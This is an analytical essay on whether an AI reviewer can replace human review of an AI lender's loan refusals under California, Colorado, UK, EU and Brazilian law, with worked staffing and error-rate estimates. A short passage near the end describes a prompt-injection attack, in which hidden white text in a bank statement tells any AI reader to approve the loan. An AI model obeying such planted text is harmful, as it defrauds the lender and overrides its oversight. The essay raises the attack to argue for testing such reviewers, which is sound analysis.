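Reading files in full is legally safer than reading summaries, but with the same staff it could help far fewer people. Suppose B's summaries omit the decisive fact in 30 of the 100 wrong refusals, and officers catch 80% of the other 70. Seven officers reading summaries would then correct 56 mistakes a day. If the same seven officers read files in full, they would get through 168 a day and correct about 13 mistakes.

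### AI recommends and an officer signs

Suppose B writes "confirm" or "reverse" at the top of each file and an officer signs it. One officer could sign all 1,000 files in a day by spending just under 29 seconds on each.

The officer's signature doesn't count as human review in California or the UK unless the officer also does the analysis. An officer who reads the payslips, considers B's recommendation and sometimes rejects it can qualify. The officer can't do that in 29 seconds per file, so the lender has only added a second machine output for the officer to approve.

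In Colorado, a score or a recommendation like B's is also "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the business reviewed it before or during the decision, according to the adopted rule as Staney quotes it. The business can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including what else they looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree. Staney writes about hiring, but the act's definition of material influence applies to lending too.

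This may let the lender avoid Colorado's duties, which apply only where the technology materially influenced the decision, but the exception looks narrow. An officer who had ten minutes and the original payslips would have some evidence to show the attorney general, but would still have received the file because of A's refusal.

Under an earlier draft, from October, the presumption arose when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that the presumption would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds, so the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to review at all.

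Crenshaw has a point about causation, since careful officers would also uphold most of A's refusals. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the lender has the officers' notes and time records. Crenshaw also welcomed the draft's grounds for rebuttal, which included an independent review of substantial information. A lender whose officers do read the files would mostly just need to record what they did.

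### Whether an AI critique helps the officer

A recommendation gives the officer a second opinion on A's decision, but the officer may defer to the recommendation just as they might defer to A. There is some experimental evidence for both effects.

The encouraging results come from OpenAI. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that a language model's critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. In the 2024 study of CriticGPT, people working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The people seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false criticisms.

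That would be useful at the lender. Working alone and without shared errors, B wrongly reverses 45 correct refusals and misses 20 wrong ones. Officers who behaved like the people in the CriticGPT study would prevent many of the 45 wrongful reversals but find few of the 20 wrong refusals that B missed.

In these tasks, once a critic points to a line of code, a programmer can often see whether the line is wrong. Only some criticisms of a loan file are as easy to check. An officer can compare "The payslip on page 6 shows 3,100, not 1,300" with the payslip, but may simply accept "The applicant's explanation seems unconvincing." The CriticGPT paper warned that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

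Other evidence is more discouraging. Baum and Laux cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen as showing that algorithmic risk assessments can change people's decisions and sometimes make them worse or less fair. One of the experiment's two tasks was lending. Participants couldn't effectively judge the assessment's accuracy, and didn't adjust their reliance on it to match its performance. They were online workers rather than loan officers, and they saw a risk score rather than a critique. The result therefore applies more closely to an officer who sees A's score than to one who reads B's objections.

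The worst case for the lender is probably when B flags no problem. If A and B share the flaw that causes 50 of the wrong refusals, the officer will see two systems agree on all 50 and have less reason to check them than without B.

Having the officer decide first could help with B's advice as well as A's score. B would then list any objections, each with a page reference, and the officer would take a second look. An officer working carefully catches 80 of the 100 wrong refusals. B would object to 16 of the remaining 20 if its errors are unrelated to A's and the officer's, or about 8 with the shared blind spot. The lender would have to pay a full staff of officers, which it wanted to avoid.

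### Officers take only the cases that AI flags

B could instead review all 1,000 refusals, let the ones it agrees with go out, and send the rest to officers. Without shared errors, it would flag 125 files, 80 of them wrong refusals. At ten minutes per file, checking all 125 would take about 21 hours and require three officers.

If the officers recognise 80% of the wrong refusals in front of them, they correct 64. That is fewer than the 80 that B would correct alone, because the officers sometimes overrule B when it is right. But they would also stop some of B's 45 mistaken reversals.

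The 125 flagged refusals can have human involvement in California and the UK, and the other 875 have none. Under the ICO's draft, designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions, so the lawyer couldn't argue in the UK that writing B's instructions for flagging involved the officers in all 1,000 refusals.

In practice, officers also see only the files that B flags as suspicious, so they miss the mistakes B can't recognise. With the shared blind spot, those 50 refusals would all go out without a person reading them, and the officers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

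### Officers check a 5% sample

In the least time-consuming arrangement that still involves real reading, B reviews all 1,000 files and officers reread 50 chosen at random. No human reviews the other 950. Since the officers are checking B, they should work from the original documents. At twenty minutes per file, the sample takes about 17 hours, which is work for just over two officers.

The ICO rejects "ad hoc spot-checking" as a form of meaningful involvement because some decisions won't receive a check. The same reason applies to a daily random sample, even though the lawyer could argue that it is planned and so isn't ad hoc. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, also describes the problem as decisions left "entirely unchecked".

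A lender might have a manager approve each day's refusals as a batch after officers had read the sample. No refusal could then go out without a person's approval, so the manager would be in the loop for every refusal under Baum and Laux's definition. But the manager would have considered at most the 50 sampled files, and the ICO wants the human to apply its criteria to each decision about a person.

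Sampling is much better for finding out whether B works. Without shared errors, B leaves 20 wrong refusals in place each day. Officers who catch 80% of the wrong refusals they see would find about 16 in a month of twenty working days. With the blind spot, B leaves 60 a day, and the officers would find about 48 in the month. The difference could be luck on any one day, but it would be hard to miss over a month. By then, though, about 1,200 people would have been wrongly refused, and the sample would have helped only about 48 of them unless the lender reopened the other files.

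The table assumes that each officer has the training and authority that the rules require.

| Arrangement | Officers needed | Human involvement in California and the UK | Would this review satisfy a Colorado applicant who asks for one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B organises the file; officer reads the key records | 21 | Yes | Probably, if the final rules allow the tool |
| B summarises; officer reads only the summary | 7 | Doubtful | No, because it omits primary evidence |
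| B recommends; officer signs without reading | 1 | No | No |
| Officers read the 125 files that B flags | 3 | For those 125 only | Only for applicants whose files an officer read |
| Officers read a random 50 | Just over 2 | For those 50 only, if they read them before the refusals go out | Only for applicants whose files an officer read |

For a Colorado review after the refusal, the August draft would have required a reviewer other than the person who made the original decision, where feasible.

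### Why the EU's AI Act may allow more

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns people's ability to oversee a system, so an arrangement can satisfy it and still fail the other tests. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer need not take part in every decision. A lender that had people review only flagged cases and a random sample might therefore have adequate oversight under the AI Act, but the GDPR would still treat the refusals nobody read as solely automated.

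An overseer's power depends on when they can act. If the lender holds refusals until five o'clock, an officer can stop one before it goes out. An analyst who reads last week's records can only change how the system treats later applicants. A manager can also act in advance, such as by requiring B to pass every case involving serious illness to an officer. Baum and Laux count all three as forms of human control, but only the officer can change a decision before it takes effect. Since Article 14 includes the power to override an output, a lender that sent refusals out instantly and sampled them a week later would have a weak case that it complied.

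Some people expect AI to do much of this supervision. The idea came up in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, Wehrung and other commenters, 2026), a discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission. The comments are users' own and don't represent the Commission's view. Wehrung doubts that many organisations will have employees supervise every AI-assisted decision, and suggests that monitoring agents could record the context of each decision, note when a person could have intervened, and check whether the legal conditions for oversight were met. On this view, Article 14 may not require a human to perform every oversight activity.

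That seems right. B could record that an officer had the payslip open for four seconds, or warn a manager that someone had approved 300 refusals in a row. But Wehrung's automated supervisors are meant to keep human oversight available and effective, so there still has to be a human overseer, a role Article 14 gives to natural persons.

Shiraki, replying in the same discussion, adds that software can verify whether an oversight step took place, but it can't supply the person's reasons if nobody recorded them at the time. If an officer upheld a refusal in June without writing down why, B could produce a plausible explanation in December, but that explanation would be worthless as evidence of what the officer thought.

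The overseers may also come to depend on B for what they know about A. Baum and Laux warn that effective oversight requires a capacity for assessment that is at least partly independent of the system. An analyst who sees only B's alerts lacks that capacity and will assume A is working well whenever B raises no alert. B is also a second system for the lender to understand, and buying it from a vendor may make independent assessment harder. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on the legal requirements for a hiring system built on other companies' models. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that missing technical information can leave the company using such a system struggling to oversee it.

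### What AI review is still good for

A lender can legally use B even where B can't replace the human reviewer. The simplest use is as an extra safeguard for decisions that the lender admits are automated. Correcting 80 wrong refusals before they go out leaves 80 fewer people with reason to complain, however the process is classified in law.

B can also produce evidence for the risk assessment that California requires when a business uses ADMT for significant decisions. B's records would show how often it disagreed with A and on what kinds of application. B can't count the mistakes it shares with A, so the lender shouldn't rely on B's figures alone, but it could compare them with the results of the officers' random sample.

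The lender would have to be honest with applicants about all this. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the notice California requires before a business uses the technology must cover the human's role in the decision. If officers read one file in twenty, the lender can't tell applicants that a person reviews every refusal.

B may be most useful for choosing which files officers review. Suppose the lender has four officers, and A and B share the blind spot. If the officers read randomly chosen files in full, they finish 96 a day and correct about 8 wrong refusals. If they instead spend ten minutes on each of the 85 files B flags, they have time to read 50 randomly chosen unflagged files in full. They then correct about 35 wrong refusals, and the 50 unflagged files give them a chance of discovering the blind spot. The other 865 refusals remain automated decisions.

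## Laws that accept a machine reviewer, or could be changed to

The lender has a much better chance of using agent B as a reviewer in Brazil than in California, Colorado, the UK or the EU. Brazil's lawmakers once gave people a right to review by a natural person, but later removed the requirement that the reviewer be a natural person.

### Brazil's missing natural person

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, covers decisions that a business bases solely on automated processing. As signed in August 2018, it let people ask for a natural person to review such a decision. That December, a provisional measure, which is a presidential order with immediate legal force, removed the reference to a natural person. Congress then had to turn the measure into an ordinary law, and in doing so it restored the human reviewer in a new paragraph.

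President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. The Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) reproduces the vetoed text and gives the reasons. Four bodies had asked for the veto, including the economy ministry and the central bank. The message argues that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It adds that the requirement would interfere with credit risk analysis and reduce the supply of consumer credit, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

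These reasons look overstated. People would have had to request a review, so a lender that refused 1,000 applicants a day and heard from one in twenty would need just over two officers, not 42. The vetoed paragraph also required the data protection authority to consider an organisation's size and processing volume, so a start-up might have faced lighter duties than a bank. The message is entirely about cost and contains no claim that a machine would review decisions as well as a person.

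Brazil's Congress let the veto of the human-review requirement stand on 2 October 2019. Serpro, the federal government's technology company, concluded in *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) that another machine could now do the review. Article 20 provides for "a review" without specifying a reviewer, and its third paragraph reads only "(Vetoed)", according to the English translation in lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*.

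Serpro's reading is hard to fault on the point it addresses. Lawmakers removed the requirement that the reviewer be human and failed to restore it, so a court that read "human" back into the article would undo that choice.

But a law that doesn't require a human reviewer can still require a real review. If the lender simply ran A again on the same data, A would presumably refuse the applicant again, and it would be odd to call that a review. Using B would more plausibly count as one, since B can read new documents and reach a different result. So even in Brazil, the lender would have to show that B considers what the applicant says.

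### What Brazil's regulator has and hasn't decided

The data protection authority, the ANPD, asked the public about this between November 2024 and January 2025. Its technical note, ANPD (2025), summarises submissions from 124 participants, 70 of whom answered on behalf of organisations that process personal data. Some argued that the legislature had deliberately excluded human review and that an effective automated review was enough. They cited the cost of adding people to processes designed to run without them, and human reviewers' own biases. Others wanted a person to review any automated decision that affects someone's life, however slightly.

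According to the note, contributors agreed on review by a qualified person but disagreed on whether human review is compulsory. These positions are compatible if most of them think human review is a good idea but disagree about whether the law requires it. The note doesn't count how many took each side, so we can't tell which view is more common. It reports contributors' views, not the regulator's own position. Furtado points out in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* that many contributors said human review should be more than symbolic where the law requires it.

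The ANPD has not settled the question and has set no date for a final rule. Its *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028*, a draft work plan, includes criteria for when a business might have to provide human intervention. It schedules an impact analysis for the first half of 2028 and a public consultation for the second half. A separate regulation on people's rights under the LGPD, due for approval in the first half of 2027, may settle procedures and deadlines for Article 20 sooner. ANPD (2026), the staff note behind the plan, confirms that the future guidelines would cover human review. If they did require a human, businesses would probably argue that a regulator can't restore a requirement that the president vetoed. One contributor to the consultation had warned the ANPD against creating expectations about human supervision that have no basis in the law.

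There seem to be no published figures on how many reviews companies carry out in Brazil, how many of them involve a person, or how often the decision changes. The courts have dealt with some disputes, and the draft plan mentions rulings about ride-hailing apps. In a 2024 case, the Superior Court of Justice held that a driver whose account a platform had suspended was entitled to know why and to ask for a review. The ruling gives the driver a chance to respond, but it doesn't settle whether a person must consider the response.

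### How Europe treated the gap

The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to its own. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026) added Brazil to these countries on 26 January 2026. The lender's lawyer might cite this as a sign that European officials consider a machine's review as good as a person's.

The decision doesn't support that. In it, the European Commission says Brazil regulates automated decisions "in a way similar to" Article 22 of the GDPR and quotes the right to request a review, but its discussion of that right doesn't address who carries out the review. The Commission also plays down the issue, saying that where a company has collected data in the EU, it expects the company making the decision will usually have a direct relationship with the person and so be subject to the GDPR anyway. Equivalence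 also doesn't require identical rules, so the Commission could approve Brazil's system as a whole without approving every part of it as a model for Europe.

### The pending AI bill

Brazil may yet require a human reviewer. The AI bill that its Senate passed in December 2024 would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review that takes account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The reference to the state of the technology could give businesses a new way to justify using a machine reviewer, by arguing that technology has made human review unnecessary.

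The bill has stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June, Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that the Chamber's president was still waiting for a deal with the Senate. By July the vote had been postponed until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that the bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached. In June a committee approved a separate consumer bill that also includes a right to human review, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

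Brazil comes closest to accepting a machine reviewer, but it did so by removing the requirement that the reviewer be human. It set no rules on how good a machine reviewer must be.

### The UK minister's power

In the UK, a minister could change whether a machine reviewer counts without a new act. Article 22D of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, lets the minister make regulations saying that in certain cases there "is, or is not, to be taken to be meaningful human involvement". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but can't amend them.

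The wording leaves room for a dispute over whether a minister could use this power to approve B. The lawyer would point to the words "to be taken to be". Laws use such phrases to treat something as true when it isn't. For example, a law might treat a letter as delivered two days after posting even if it got lost. On that reading, regulations could say that a review by a certified AI system is to be taken to be human involvement. A critic would answer that Parliament gave ministers the power to clarify which kinds of human involvement are meaningful, such as whether a two-minute check is enough, and that a minister who counted a decision with no human in it would be rewriting the test. The critic's reading seems more likely to win.

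Some members of the House of Lords worried that this power left too much to ministers, and wanted the act itself to define "meaningful". The final act still doesn't define it. Ministers have less freedom over the safeguards for solely automated decisions, which include a right to human intervention. They can add safeguards, or rule that a particular measure doesn't satisfy the existing ones, but they can't remove any.

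A minister can't declare that B provides the human intervention an applicant gets after a refusal but, if the lawyer is right about "to be taken to be", could declare that B's earlier review was human involvement. The refusal would then no longer count as automated, and the applicant would lose the right to human intervention along with the other safeguards. No minister appears to have used the power.

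### AI prescribers

American lawmakers have considered giving software a human role more openly, by redefining the role. Under federal law, a pharmacy can dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would add AI to the meaning of "practitioner". A state statute would have to authorise the AI to prescribe the drug, and the Food and Drug Administration would have to clear or approve the AI as a device. The bill went to a House committee and has not become law.

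This bill is drafted much more clearly than Brazil's deletion. It makes the legislature's decision explicit and requires one body to test the product before it gets the role. A state that wanted to accept B could similarly define "reviewer" to include an AI system that a regulator had approved for lending. But the bill sets no error rate and leaves the standard to the agency, and no equivalent agency tests software for reviewing loans.

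Utah has gone further in practice by letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

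Under this scheme, the AI gains independence in stages as its prescriptions pass review. When a reviewer finds no errors in n cases, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3/n. So 100 prescriptions without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as about 3%, and 500 with one of about 0.6%. Such a record may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be weak evidence of safety for drugs that can kill.

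The same numbers wouldn't work for the lender. B would pass its 500th file during its first morning, long before anyone could notice that it was mishandling seasonal workers. A lending version would have to base its stages on time and on the number of mistakes officers had examined.

Nolla's AI also makes the first decision, and the physician is the reviewer. Utah has accepted that most decisions of one narrow kind don't need a human check after a trial period, but it hasn't accepted an AI in place of a human reviewer to check another AI.

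### The argument for changing the law

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) comes closest to a principled case for accepting a machine reviewer. Huq mainly discusses state decisions. He considers four reasons for a right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate across the population, that people need to take part and hear reasons, that a machine's decision isn't properly reasoned or individual, and that machine decisions harm others. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. In most cases where machines are technically suited to the task, he would instead give people a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

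In statistics, a system is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. If A gives 1,000 borrowers a 20% chance of default, about 200 of them should default. Applicants need more than calibration. If 10% of all applicants would default, a system that gave every applicant a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell a reliable borrower from an unreliable one. Huq's proposed right is also meant to address discrimination and due process, but a legislature that adopted his phrase would have to specify what it requires beyond calibration.

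Huq's proposal also applies to A before B. An applicant with the right he proposes would complain that the lender had built A badly, and the remedy would be to improve A, which would also help people who never ask for a review. On this view, a reviewer of any kind is a second-best solution.

The case for accepting B is more practical:

1. Human review rules exist at least partly to correct wrong decisions.
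2. A tested AI reviewer may correct more of them than officers do at the workloads businesses are willing to pay for.
3. The law gives a business no credit for using one.
4. So the law should give it some credit.

Step 2 depends on the tests, and step 3 is nearly right. A business may use B as an extra safeguard today, which reduces complaints, but its legal duties stay the same. If B is the only safeguard available, a lender will sometimes use none.

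### The argument against

A legislature should worry most about how much credit step 4 would give B's review. In California, adequate human involvement removes the notices, the opt-out and the access rights. If B's review had the same effect, applicants would lose the information they need to discover the errors that A and B share, in the cases where nobody else is checking for them. Brazil's rule is safer because a review answers the applicant's request without making the original decision count as a human one. A careful law would follow Brazil and let B's review count as a review, but leave the lender's other duties in place.

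A second objection is that B can change suddenly, whereas an officer who qualifies this year will probably still be competent next year. B's vendor may replace the underlying model every few months, and the lender can adjust B's settings at any time, so any approval may soon be for a version that is no longer in use.

B can also be manipulated in a way that officers can't. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a bank statement, instructing any AI that reads it to approve the loan. An officer wouldn't see the line, and wouldn't obey it if they did. Developers train models to resist such instructions, but the law would have to require evidence that B resists them in loan documents.

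Finally, the change would be hard to undo. A lender that has let 42 officers go can't bring them back in a week if B turns out to be worse than the tests suggested, and fewer people would still know how to judge a file. People who think dignity entitles applicants to a human's attention will reject B whatever the tests show and whatever conditions are set.

### What a careful law would require

One contributor to the ANPD's consultation said an effective human review needs an impartial reviewer with access to all the relevant information, a deadline, confidentiality, and a way to appeal. Most of these requirements would also apply to B. But a legislature would have to test a machine for many qualities that it can presume in a trained person.

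The first condition would be measured error rates on real cases, covering both the wrong refusals that B misses and the sound ones it reverses. Suppose the law wanted B's catch rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and the rate was around 80%. The standard formula gives the number of wrong refusals the lender would need to examine:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

Because only one refusal in ten is wrong, officers would have to reread about 2,460 randomly chosen files to find that many. If two officers read each file separately, so that one could catch what the other missed, and each reading took twenty minutes, the work would take about 1,640 hours, or 41 working days for five officers. The lender could do this now, at least for plain errors such as a misread payslip. Where good officers disagree, the best available measure would be how often B agrees with a panel of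 them. The law would also have to set a pass mark, and the fairest seems to be the rate officers achieve on the same files when they have enough time.

The second condition would be that testing shows B to be independent of A, the system it reviews. B's catch rate on A's real mistakes already reflects the blind spots the two share, provided the officers can see them, but it doesn't show which cases those blind spots affect. B might catch 80% of mistakes overall but almost none of those about seasonal workers, so the law should require separate results for each kind of applicant and mistake. The lender would have to repeat the test whenever either system changed, since one update could leave both running on the same underlying model. If each changed four times a year, the eight rounds of testing would take about 13,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly seven officers. That is expensive,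 but still far less than the work of 42. Lenders can only partly meet this condition today, because no test can measure how many of A's mistakes both B and the officers miss.

The law would also need to require the lender to name a person who is responsible for B and has the power to stop it. Appointing someone would be easy, but ensuring that they can actually use that power would be harder. The law could help by requiring their approval for each change to B's settings and by forbidding the lender to reward them for fewer reversals.

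The lender could just as easily record, for every file, the documents B read, its verdict and stated reasons, and its version and settings. An outside auditor could then rerun B on a sample of the files. B's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the auditor should rely more on changing one fact in a file and seeing whether the verdict changes.

The last condition would be a final appeal to a human with time to read the file. The lender could meet it now at modest cost. With the blind spot that A and B share, B would reverse 85 refusals a day and confirm 915. If one in twenty of the 915 applicants appealed, two officers could keep up with the 46 files. About three of the 46 would be wrong refusals, so the appeal would help very few of the 60 people whom A had wrongly refused and B had not caught. But most of those three would come from the blind spot, and the applicants would explain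 how they earn their living. After a month the officers would have corrected about 40 refusals of seasonal workers, and someone would probably ask why the system kept refusing them.
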